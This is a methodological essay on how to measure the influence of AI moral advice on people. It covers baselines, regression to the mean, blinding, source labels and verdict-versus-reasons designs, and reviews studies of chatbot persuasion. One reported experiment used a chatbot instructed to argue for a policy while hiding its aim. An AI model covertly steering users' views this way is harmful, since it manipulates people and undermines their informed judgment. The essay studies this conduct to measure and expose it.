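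A model biased toward answering "no" could say "no" both to "Is octopus farming wrong?" and to "Is octopus farming acceptable?" The human participants didn't show this bias, so a careless or dishonest researcher could change how much people appear to agree with the AI by choosing the wording. If 80% of people hold the same view under either wording, their agreement with the AI could be 80% on one question and 20% on the other.

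These were models from 2024, and newer ones seem steadier. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 dilemmas to 16 models, including several from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series, wording each proposed action as both "They should" and "They should not". The commercial models were mostly steadier than the small ones, but agreement between models still fell from 73% to 59% when "not" was added. Rejecting both statements can be coherent, since someone may think an act is permitted but not required, but this hardly explains the shifts because only 1 of the 198 responses that human coders labelled took that position. The coders also found that 13% of responses gave reasons that contradicted their own decision, which would complicate a study that shows participants both.

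Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* varied the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, and a model gave the same verdict under all three arrangements in only 36% of cases.

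Repeating an identical question doesn't reveal any of this. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports almost perfectly consistent answers from most of 43 models when the same political questions were repeated with randomness turned down. It nevertheless concludes that a model has no single underlying ideology, because its positions depend on the wording and on the role it has been told to play. So the sessions in step 2 should use several wordings, including reversed ones. If the AI's answer is "wrong" in 95% of them, researchers can fairly call that its verdict. If the split is 60 to 40, they can still pick one answer and test how it affects people, but saying that people agree with the AI no longer means much.

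### Why memory can't replace a baseline

Krügel and colleagues then tested how ChatGPT's contradictory answers affected people. They showed American participants one of the answers and then one version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, someone can divert the trolley towards one person. In the other, someone can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Participants' judgments shifted towards the advice they had read, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority's judgment.

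The researchers then asked whether participants would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. Only 67% thought the other participants would have. Some of the 80% must have been right, but participants' reports of what they would have judged also followed the advice. A computer had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have had about the same views beforehand. If people could accurately work out what they would have thought, those advised to sacrifice the one person and those advised against it would have reported similar unadvised judgments. Instead, in three of four comparisons, these reports followed the advice about as closely as the actual judgments did.

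The experiment can't show how many people would have reached either verdict independently, because every participant received advice. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. They had announced this rule beforehand, but excluding people after they have read the advice can leave groups that are no longer comparable. Even so, the result is a strong reason to distrust anyone's memory of an earlier moral view. If Marta says after the conversation that she was always against octopus farming, researchers need the answer she ticked before it to check this.

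### Regression to the mean

If researchers use baselines to recruit only people who disagree with the AI, then count how many come to agree with it, they will overstate its influence, because some people would change their answers even if the AI did nothing.

Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 400 have the settled view that octopus farming is wrong and 600 that it isn't. Each person has a one in ten chance of ticking the opposite of their settled view, because they misread the question or are in an odd mood. On the first survey, 540 of the 600 tick "not wrong", and so do 40 of the 400. The researchers invite these 580 to talk with the AI, which has no effect on any of them, and then survey them again. Of the 540, 54 now tick "wrong" by accident. Of the 40 who ticked "not wrong" by accident the first time, 36 now tick "wrong", which was their view all along. That makes 90 apparent converts out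 of 580, or about 16%.

Across all 1,000 people, nothing would have happened: 42% tick "wrong" on the first survey, and 42% would on the second. The converts come from selecting people partly for their slips. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an unusual first score to score closer to average the next time. On a numerical scale its expected size is easy to work out. If the average is m, the correlation between first and second answers is r, and the two are related in a straight line, people who first score x will on average score

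m + r(x − m)

the second time. With an average of 50 and a correlation of 0.75, people who rated the wrongness of octopus farming at 80 will come back at 72.5, and those who rated it at 20 will come back at 27.5. An AI that argued against each person's first answer would seem to have moved both groups by 7.5 points.

Researchers can fix this by choosing the 580 first and then randomly assigning them to the AI or to a control group that is simply asked again. Both groups should then contain about the same share of slips, so if 40% of the AI group and 16% of the control group switch to "wrong", slips don't explain the 24-point difference. Tamura and colleagues reported reversals of more than 30% after ChatGPT's counterarguments, which also need to be compared with how often people reverse a judgment when someone merely asks them twice.

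### When the first question changes the second answer

Asking a baseline question can itself change participants' views or their later answers. Marta may start thinking about octopuses as soon as she reads the question. She may stick to her first answer to look consistent. Or, when she sees the same question again after talking to a chatbot, she may realise that the researchers are looking for a change and report one.

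The Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, detects such effects by asking only half the participants for their views first. Within each half, one group is shown the AI's verdict and the other is left to reflect. The bottom row here uses the percentages from the original octopus example, and the top row is invented to go with it.

| | Agree after the AI's verdict | Agree after reflection | AI influence |
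|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 66% | 52% | 14 points |
| Not asked first | 70% | 48% | 22 points |

Asking participants for their views beforehand raised agreement in the reflection group by 4 points, perhaps because they began thinking about the question sooner. It lowered agreement in the AI group by 4 points, perhaps because some participants defended their first answer. A study that asked everyone beforehand would therefore have estimated the AI's influence at 14 points, compared with 22 among participants who weren't asked. For most purposes the 22-point estimate is better, because people who consult a chatbot at home haven't just filled in a questionnaire on the same topic.

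With 400 people per group, the 8-point gap between 14 and 22 has a margin of error of more than 9 points either way, so asking first may have made no difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take over 1,400 people per group. Researchers who can't recruit that many can instead ask the baseline question a few weeks earlier, among twenty questions about other things, and hope that people forget their answers. This will probably weaken the effect of asking first, but researchers can only check that if they include groups that aren't asked the baseline question.

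### Moral advice in real conversations

Data from ordinary chatbot use include no baseline measure of users' views and no control group. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They used a Claude model to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They considered value judgments at risk when users handed their moral judgments over to the AI. Severe cases, such as a user telling the chatbot that they trust only its ethical guidance, occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Milder forms were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of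 the three distortions. Users at risk of value distortion typically asked questions like "am I wrong" and rarely pushed back on the answer.

The study distinguishes potential distortion from actual distortion. A conversation counted as actual value distortion only if it showed that the user adopted a moral stance from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. If the user reflected on the AI's view and felt the new position was her own, the study counted the change as genuine moral learning, even if she had completely changed her mind. It found no actual value distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, but it found distorted beliefs in 0.048% and distorted actions in 0.018%.

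Sharma and colleagues rightly warn against taking that zero as evidence that values weren't distorted. A user who defers to the AI and never regrets it doesn't meet the definition, and one who regrets it a month later is unlikely to return to the same chat to say so. The rating instructions also list "I've decided" as a sign of legitimate development, in contrast to "you convinced me". But most participants in the trolley experiment regarded their judgment as their own, including many whom random advice had apparently swayed.

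The value figures also leave out mirroring, because the instructions exclude cases where the AI merely validates a moral judgment the user already held. That exclusion is reasonable in a study of whether AI overrides people's values, but it means we can't tell from the rates how often users and Claude agreed because Claude had adopted the user's view.

The transcripts also can't show what these users would have concluded without Claude. A user might ask whether to leave her partner, hear that she should, and write that she has decided to go. She may have made up her mind the week before, or she may have been about to stay. Her messages could be the same in either case, so reading more conversations like hers wouldn't distinguish the two.

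## Hiding who or what wrote the argument

If Marta knows that an argument against octopus farming came from an AI, she may accept it because she thinks AIs know a great deal, or dismiss it because she thinks machines shouldn't talk about ethics. Researchers can prevent both reactions by not telling her the source. This is called blinding. In a blinded drug trial, for example, patients don't know whether their pill contains the drug. In the octopus example, the group that read the AI's reasons without a label was blinded.

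Researchers can hide who or what wrote an argument in three ways. They can show people the argument without naming its source. They can show everyone the same argument, but tell one group that an AI wrote it and another that a person did. Or they can let participants chat with a partner who may be an AI or a person, without telling them which. Changing only the label best isolates the effect of the stated source, because every group reads the same words. In a chat, the AI and the person make different arguments, so one may persuade more people because its arguments are better.

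### The same text under different labels

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the arguments. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the author was an expert AI model and another that it was a human policy expert. A third group saw no label.

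Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI label and no label gave almost identical results. Participants had noticed the labels, and about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human one.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. Its 95% interval includes the possibility that the AI label reduced the shift by up to 2.9 points, nearly a third of the total. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and people may care more about the source on moral questions. Since every group read GPT-4o's argument, the experiment doesn't measure independent convergence.

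Labels did matter somewhat in a study of ethical advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants saw Appiah's advice beside GPT-4's and chose the more useful. They chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time when they didn't know who had written which, and 46.8% of the time when they did. Another group had to choose an adviser before reading any advice, and they chose the AI only 27.4% of the time.

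The 7-point drop may be larger than the label effect in the policy experiment because people compared two pieces of advice side by side, which makes it natural to ask who wrote each. They also judged how useful the advice was, and someone can find advice useful without accepting its verdict. Landes and colleagues, and Krügel and colleagues in 2026, have also compared labels on moral advice.

### Moral Turing tests

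A computer passes a Turing test if people can't tell its answers from a person's. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues adapted the test to moral explanations. They asked philosophy undergraduates and GPT-4 why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, were or weren't wrong. They kept the best student answer to each question and showed 286 American adults the ten pairs of answers without saying who or what wrote them.

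People rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, more trustworthy and more virtuous than the student's. On average, they sided with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than they did with the student. When the researchers then asked who had written the passages, without suggesting a computer, only seven people thought of AI. But once participants learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, between 58% and 82% identified it correctly, depending on the pair.

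*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from the ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's.

None of these ratings measures agreement with a verdict that people might otherwise have rejected. The student and GPT-4 both answered that robbing a man at gunpoint is wrong, so participants who preferred GPT-4's answer were choosing between two explanations of a view they already held.

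In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) told participants from the start that some answers came from AI and paid them for each correct guess about an answer's source. The AI answers came from two older OpenAI models, and participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time with one and 71% with the other. In dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five people, participants agreed with the AI's answers more than with the human ones. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whether or not they had guessed correctly.

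Garcia and colleagues describe this as a prejudice against AI, but they didn't assign participants' beliefs about the source at random, so the disagreement may have come first. A participant who dislikes an answer may decide that a machine must have written it. To measure how a belief about the source affects agreement, researchers have to create the belief themselves, as Gallegos and colleagues did by assigning labels at random.

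### What gives the AI away

Removing the label doesn't blind participants who can tell from the writing who or what produced it. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, 70% of participants mentioned word choice as a difference between the passages, and 70% mentioned length. The researchers had capped GPT-4's answers at 600 characters, corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", but GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

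Polished writing can also change how good an argument seems. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a 2025 reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the AI's high ratings to its style. If that is right, blinded readers who prefer the AI's answer may be responding to how well it is written.

To check whether blinding worked, researchers can ask participants who they think wrote the argument, and let them answer "don't know". A common summary of the answers is Bang's index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) explain in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. For one group,

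Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / (correct + incorrect + "don't know").

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if equal numbers guess correctly and wrongly. In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group, 31% thought an AI had written the argument, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The index is 0.31 − 0.39 = −0.08, so participants generally couldn't tell from the text that an AI had written it.

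Suppose that in the octopus study 400 people read the AI's reasons and another 400 read a philosopher's reasons for the same verdict, both without a label.

| Who wrote the reasons | Guess AI | Guess a person | Don't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 180 | 100 | 120 | (180 − 100) / 400 = 0.20 |
| The philosopher | 160 | 110 | 130 | (110 − 160) / 400 = −0.125 |

The total includes the 120 people who don't know. Leaving them out would raise the AI group's index to 80 / 280, or 0.29, and make the blinding look worse than it was. With 400 people, the index of 0.20 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list 0.2 and 0.3 as customary limits for successful blinding, but call them ad hoc and advise against relying on them too much.

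Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, object that Bang's index assumes people with no idea will guess each source equally often. In one acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients who received real acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 36 of 45 who received a sham version. The index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, which looks like a failure of blinding, even though nearly the same share of each group thought the treatment was real. Petroff and colleagues would compare the groups' guesses directly. They would also drop the "don't know" option, because how often people choose it depends on how staff ask the question. In one heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another.

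By Petroff and colleagues' standard, the blinding in the octopus table is quite good, since 45% of the AI's readers and 40% of the philosopher's readers guess that an AI wrote the argument. This allows a fair comparison of the two arguments, but it doesn't keep the AI's authority out of the result, because the 45% who think they are reading an AI may defer to it. If every reader in both groups assumed that an AI had written the text, the blinding would be perfect by the same standard, even though the unlabelled groups would in effect have an AI label. A study of deference therefore needs Bang's figure for the AI group as well as the comparison between groups.

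Researchers should ask participants to guess the argument's source after the moral question, because asking "Was this written by an AI?" makes people suspect that it was. By then, however, their guesses may depend on whether they liked the argument, so researchers shouldn't simply drop everyone who guessed correctly.

### Rewriting the arguments in one style

Researchers can make the source harder to guess by rewriting the AI's argument and the philosopher's in the same plain style.

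1. List the claims in each argument.
2. Have an editor who doesn't know the sources rewrite both to the same length and format, without the first person.
3. Have someone else check that every claim has survived and that the editor has added none.
4. Show the new versions to a small separate group and ask them to guess the sources.

Garcia and colleagues changed only the AI's side, using a language model to shorten one set of AI answers, add typing errors and imitate human examples. Correct identification fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Participants still treated typing errors as a sign of a human author, although the AI's answers now contained just as many. Words connected with weighing costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing", also still marked answers as the AI's.

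Editing can hide only some of the clues to who or what wrote an argument. An editor can adjust the length of an argument about sacrificing one person to save five, but can't remove the idea of saving people without changing the argument. In the octopus study, the philosopher might describe watching an octopus explore a tank, which a chatbot can't truthfully do. Cutting that description makes the source harder to guess, but readers no longer see the philosopher's real case. If a language model does the editing, both arguments may also sound like AI.

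Meincke and colleagues took a lighter approach and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. This keeps the expert's text intact and suits a study of whether the AI's advice is as good as his. It also means the AI might write better than it does in ordinary use.

### Chatting with an undisclosed partner

Live conversation gives participants many more clues about who or what is writing, including how fast the replies arrive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with either an AI or a human persuader. The experiments were single-blind, so the people being persuaded weren't told which they had. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

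On British policy questions, the debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching based on the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from how much information it could supply.

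The researchers didn't ask people to guess who their partner was, because many took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones, so the study has no Bang's index. People did rate the slower AI as 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, which suggests that length and speed had helped them recognise the AI. Some of the AI's lead could have come from people who recognised an AI and trusted it more, although the null results on labels make this less likely.

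Blinding removes any extra weight Marta would give an argument because an AI wrote it, but she can still be swayed by an argument that is unusually skilful or leaves things out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing false claims. Whether people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. In the octopus study, even perfect blinding would leave the 10-point gap between unaided reflection and the AI's unlabelled reasons. Some of that gap may come from people learning about octopus sentience, and some from their not being told about the wild fisheries that farming is supposed to protect.

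### When people know the chatbot wants to persuade them

A blinded reader also doesn't know the argument's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much this matters in a preregistered experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. A third received no disclosure, a third saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and the rest saw the same label together with the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

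| What people were told | Average shift towards the bot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That it was an AI | 13.1 points |
| That it was an AI, what it would argue and how | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points. But 98–99% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot, including those who had seen no label. For the unlabelled group, Bang's index would be at least 0.96. So the experiment shows that a label has little effect when people already know they're talking to a chatbot, but not whether they would have responded differently to an argument they believed came from a person.

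Disclosing the bot's purpose cut the shift roughly in half. People in that group reported arguing back more in their heads, so they may have examined the bot's claims more carefully. They may also have changed their minds as much as the others but reported less change because they didn't want to admit that a bot with secret instructions had influenced them. This would be a demand effect that makes the AI look less persuasive than it was. Either way, a study that hides the persuader's purpose can make an argument look about twice as convincing as it would if participants knew that purpose.

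The remaining 6.3 points aren't independent convergence, because these people had still heard the bot's case. Disclosure also doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the truth, since someone who learns that a bot was told to persuade her may reject its sound arguments along with its poor ones. When someone simply asks a chatbot what it thinks of octopus farming, there may be no persuasive instructions to disclose. Results from chatbots that were told to persuade people may therefore not apply to ordinary advice.

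### The ethics of false labels

Unlike withholding the source, a false label gives participants a false belief. Gallegos and colleagues told a third of their participants that an argument written by GPT-4o came from a human policy expert. Participants had agreed to what they understood to be a public opinion survey. At the end, the researchers told them the study's purpose and the argument's true author. Stanford's ethics board had approved the plan.

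Falsely labeling the source of a moral argument deserves more caution than doing so for an argument about college sport, because someone might end a relationship or report a colleague on advice she thinks came from an ethicist. Researchers can reduce the risk by using questions participants don't have to act on, such as octopus farming, and by correcting the label before participants leave. They can also say on the consent form that they will withhold or misstate some details until the end. This may make participants a little more suspicious, but it lets anyone who objects to being misled decline to take part.

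The usual debriefing tells participants who or what really wrote the argument, but it may not reverse the argument's effect on their opinions. If people change their opinions by about the same amount whichever author they believe wrote it, learning the true author afterwards probably won't change them back. Marta might still hold the opinion she took from her "ethicist" after learning that it was a chatbot. A fair debriefing would therefore also show her the strongest considerations that the argument left out and correct any false claims. The debriefing must come after the last measurement, so if the researchers want to question her again in a month, she stays misinformed about the author until then.

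Participants should be able to withdraw their answers once they learn who or what wrote the argument. Researchers then need to report how many withdrew from each group, since people who were falsely told that an ethicist wrote it may withdraw more often than people who saw an accurate AI label.

Many studies can avoid lying. Meincke and colleagues measured the effect of a label by comparing true labels with no label. Researchers can also ask an ethicist to review the AI's argument and, if she accepts it, tell readers that an ethicist endorses it. For a study of deference, this may be close enough to saying that she wrote it, because readers would still be relying on her judgment.

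## Verdicts without reasons and reasons without verdicts

The AI group in the octopus study read a verdict and the reasons for it on the same page, and 70% of them agreed. The reasons may have convinced them, or the verdict that octopus farming is wrong might have been enough on its own. Researchers can find out with a two-by-two design, which randomly assigns people to four groups. One group sees only the AI's verdict, one only its reasons, one both, and one sees neither and reflects alone.

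The table uses percentages from the earlier example. Every group that reads anything from the AI should know it came from the AI, so we assume that 58% still agree after reading the reasons on a page that names the AI as their source.

| | No reasons | The AI's reasons | What the reasons add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 48% | 58% | 10 points |
| The AI's verdict | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| What the verdict adds | 18 points | 12 points | |

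The reasons add 10 points among people who haven't seen the verdict but only 4 among people who have. This can happen because someone who would change her mind after reading about octopus sentience might also change it after seeing only the AI's verdict, and she can only change it once. Statisticians call the 6-point shortfall an interaction. Averaging each component's effect with and without the other gives 7 points for the reasons and 15 for the verdict, which add up to the AI's full 22. This split is convenient, but it doesn't mean that the reasons convinced exactly 7 people in every hundred.

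As in the Solomon design, 400 people per group are too few to measure an interaction of this size. A study would need about 2,000 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But even a small study should include all four groups. Researchers who ran only the bottom row would see the reasons add 4 points and might conclude that reasons hardly matter, even though the same reasons would add 10 points among people who hadn't heard the verdict. The two main experiments on AI moral advice ran only the bottom row.

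### Reasons without a verdict

It is hard to give people an AI's reasons without revealing its verdict. An argument about how octopuses suffer in tanks obviously suggests that keeping them there is wrong. Researchers can delete the conclusion and any words like "cruel", then ask participants which answer they think the AI would give. If nearly all of them guess correctly, the reasons-only group knows the verdict too, although its members had to infer it themselves.

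People seem to learn more from an AI's explanation when they have to draw the conclusion themselves. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Some people received a recommendation from a simulated AI with an explanation, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. They chose better than people without help, but a later question that depended on the same fact showed that they had not learned it. In a separate experiment, the AI gave only the explanation. People again chose better, and they also learned, a result that held up in a repeat of the experiment with 300 people.

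Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, came close to the full two-by-two design with a word puzzle. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with no AI, with a recommendation, with a recommendation and an explanation, or with evidence to explore but no recommendation. A fifth group had a recommendation and could explore alternatives. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. The study measured this threshold using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell cases apart from how much evidence they demand. The threshold fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and 0.34 with an explained one. With evidence alone it fell by 0.09, which could be chance. By a rough calculation, the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 could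 also be chance, so the experiment doesn't firmly separate the effect of evidence from that of a bare recommendation. People exploring the evidence also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given a bare recommendation. A moral study would need to record such differences, since thinking time can change an answer.

In a medical study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people made better diagnoses when they were given a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation, but the summary alone made no significant difference. The paper suggests that a conflicting recommendation may challenge people to reconsider in a way that information doesn't.

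All these tasks have right answers. For moral questions, the closest match to a reasons-only group comes from an experiment without AI. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people decide a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both, with no adviser recommending either. As the title suggests, the effect of reasons alone may not be large. But these people had already chosen an answer before they read the reasons, which participants in the octopus study's reasons-only group would not have done.

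### Advice with the argument cut out

In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl followed up their earlier trolley experiment by removing the argument from ChatGPT's advice. A journal published the study in 2026 as *Justification optional*, but the data date from May 2023 and the advice from December 2022.

Participants read a transcript of ChatGPT's advice on sacrificing one person to save five, then judged whether to push the stranger in the bridge version of the trolley problem. Some saw the full answer, while others saw only its one sentence of advice, word for word, without the argument. The advice was either for or against the sacrifice, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser, which made eight groups. As in the earlier experiment, they analysed only people who could identify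 both the adviser and the advice, which left 1,269.

| Share who accepted pushing the stranger | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advised it | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT advised against it | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser advised it | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser advised against it | 18% | 19% |

Reversing the advice changed acceptance by 43 to 59 points. Removing the reasons never changed it by more than 7 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Participants did notice the reasons, since they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 out of 6) than without one (3.29).

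Krügel and colleagues think people find moral dilemmas so uncomfortable that they accept any advice that gets them out, then persuade themselves that the advice made sense. As evidence, they point out that among people who followed the reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought the same text came from a moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79). People also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the adviser, so perhaps they compensated by exaggerating how good its argument was.

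A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's name may carry less authority, so the people who follow its advice are mostly those whom the argument impressed. They would then rate the argument highly without rationalising anything. The journal version makes a weaker claim, that advice "might offer" an easy way out.

### Philosophers, potted plants and squirrels

Landes and colleagues studied the question with everyday dilemmas instead of trolley problems. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover that you could get $300 online. For each dilemma, GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice favouring the selfish option and four favouring the generous one.

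The first study had 189 British participants and was not preregistered. Participants read the advice, attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD, and marked their answers on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish end than those who read generous advice. The adviser's name made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

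In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. Half of them used a version that the researchers had instructed to be useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this version far lower, but its earlier useless answers didn't significantly change how they responded when it gave the same sensible advice as the good one. The selfish and generous advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart when it came from the good chatbot and 29 points apart when it came from the bad one. Allowing for chance, the bad record could have reduced the chatbot's influence by about 5 points at most.

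The third study, with 663 people, used only selfish advice from a good chatbot and varied the reasons given for it. One group read the original argument for taking the $300. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make the text as long as the others. The last group read an argument that laptops can become sentient and might resent being sold for $200, supported by testimony from fortune-telling squirrels.

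The bare recommendation moved people 7 points towards the selfish option, and the good reasons did not move them significantly further. The absurd reasons moved them 7 points the other way, though the researchers hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI one answer at a time. They check that the advice seems good enough and then accept it because the AI recommended it, as a programmer might run generated code after glancing at it. This explains why the squirrels failed while a summary of the dilemma succeeded. It also fits Krügel and colleagues' experiment, in which the one-sentence advice contained nothing to object to.

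The researchers chose the laptop dilemma and one about a used car for the second study because AI advice on these had clearly swayed people in the first. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to questions where people are harder to persuade.

### When a difference is too small to matter

Both papers rely on finding no significant difference between advice with reasons and advice without. A difference is significant if it is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If a study finds no significant difference, the true difference may be zero, or the study may have been too small to detect a real one.

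An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that a difference is negligible.

1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 5 points.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of +5 points or more.
3. Test whether they also rule out a true difference of −5 points or less.
4. If they rule out both, treat the two kinds of advice as equivalent within 5 points.

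With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking whether it lies entirely between −5 and +5.

Take the people whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger. There were 346 of them. Assume that half saw reasons and half didn't, so there are 173 in each group. The standard error of the difference between 70% and 77% is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 173 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 173) = 0.047, or 4.7 points.

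The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 7.8 points, either side of the observed −7 points. It runs from about −15 to +1, well outside the range of −5 to +5. The next table gives the same calculation for the other groups, again assuming equal halves. It shows the percentage who followed the advice, so if 27% accepted pushing when ChatGPT advised against it, the table lists 73%.

| Advice | Followed with reasons | Followed without | Effect of reasons | 90% interval |
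|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, push | 70% | 77% | −7 points | −15 to 1 |
| ChatGPT, don't push | 73% | 77% | −4 points | −12 to 4 |
| Moral adviser, push | 75% | 78% | −3 points | −11 to 5 |
| Moral adviser, don't push | 82% | 81% | +1 point | −7 to 9 |
| Average of all four | | | −3 points | −7 to 1 |

None of the four comparisons shows equivalence within 5 points, and neither does their average. The average would show equivalence with a margin of 10 points, which is why researchers have to set the margin before they see the results. Showing equivalence within 5 points for a single comparison would take about 1,300 people in each group.

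Still, the interval for the average stops at about +1, so the reasons are unlikely to have made people noticeably more willing to follow the advice. They may have made the advice less effective, by up to 7 points. This is plausible because an argument gives readers something to disagree with.

The laptop study does not prove that reasons made no difference. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that good reasons moved people about 3 points further than the bare recommendation, with a 90% interval from just below zero to about 6. At the top of that range, good reasons would have nearly doubled the bare recommendation's 7-point effect.

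### An experiment in which reasons mattered

In Asch's conformity experiments, participants answered questions after hearing other people, who were secretly working with the experimenter, agree on a different answer. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, from June 2026, adapted this method to moral dilemmas with 165 people in Russia. Some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unusual answers. Others heard those answers in a robotic voice that they believed was an AI but was actually recorded. For some of them, the recordings gave only the answers. For others, they added a sentence or two of justification, such as that a choice would save more lives. A control group answered without any influence.

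The paper measures conformity by how far people's answers deviated from a reference answer, with lower scores meaning more conformity. The average deviation was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that explained itself and 1.56 with the AI that gave brief answers. On this reading, reasons made a large difference, since the two AIs differed by 0.8 standard deviations. The explaining AI didn't differ significantly from the human majority.

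The description of the scoring is confusing, however. The reference answers reportedly came from the control group, who had faced no pressure. If so, a low score would mean that people had stuck to the normal answer despite the AI, which would reverse the result. The interviews support the published reading, since people who heard brief answers called the AI soulless or badly trained, while people who heard explanations often said that it had guided them. But the interviews can't show how the researchers calculated the score. The claim that the explaining AI matched the human majority also needs an equivalence test. The difference was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.15, so its 90% interval reaches about 0.35, slightly more than the gap between the two AIs.

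Participants also wrote each answer on a private form after saying it aloud. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the explaining AI and 0.8% for the brief one. Most of the agreement people expressed in front of the actors may therefore have been insincere. The paper infers that the explaining AI changed people's minds. That may be right, but matching answers alone don't prove it, because someone who ignored the AI would also have said and written the same thing.

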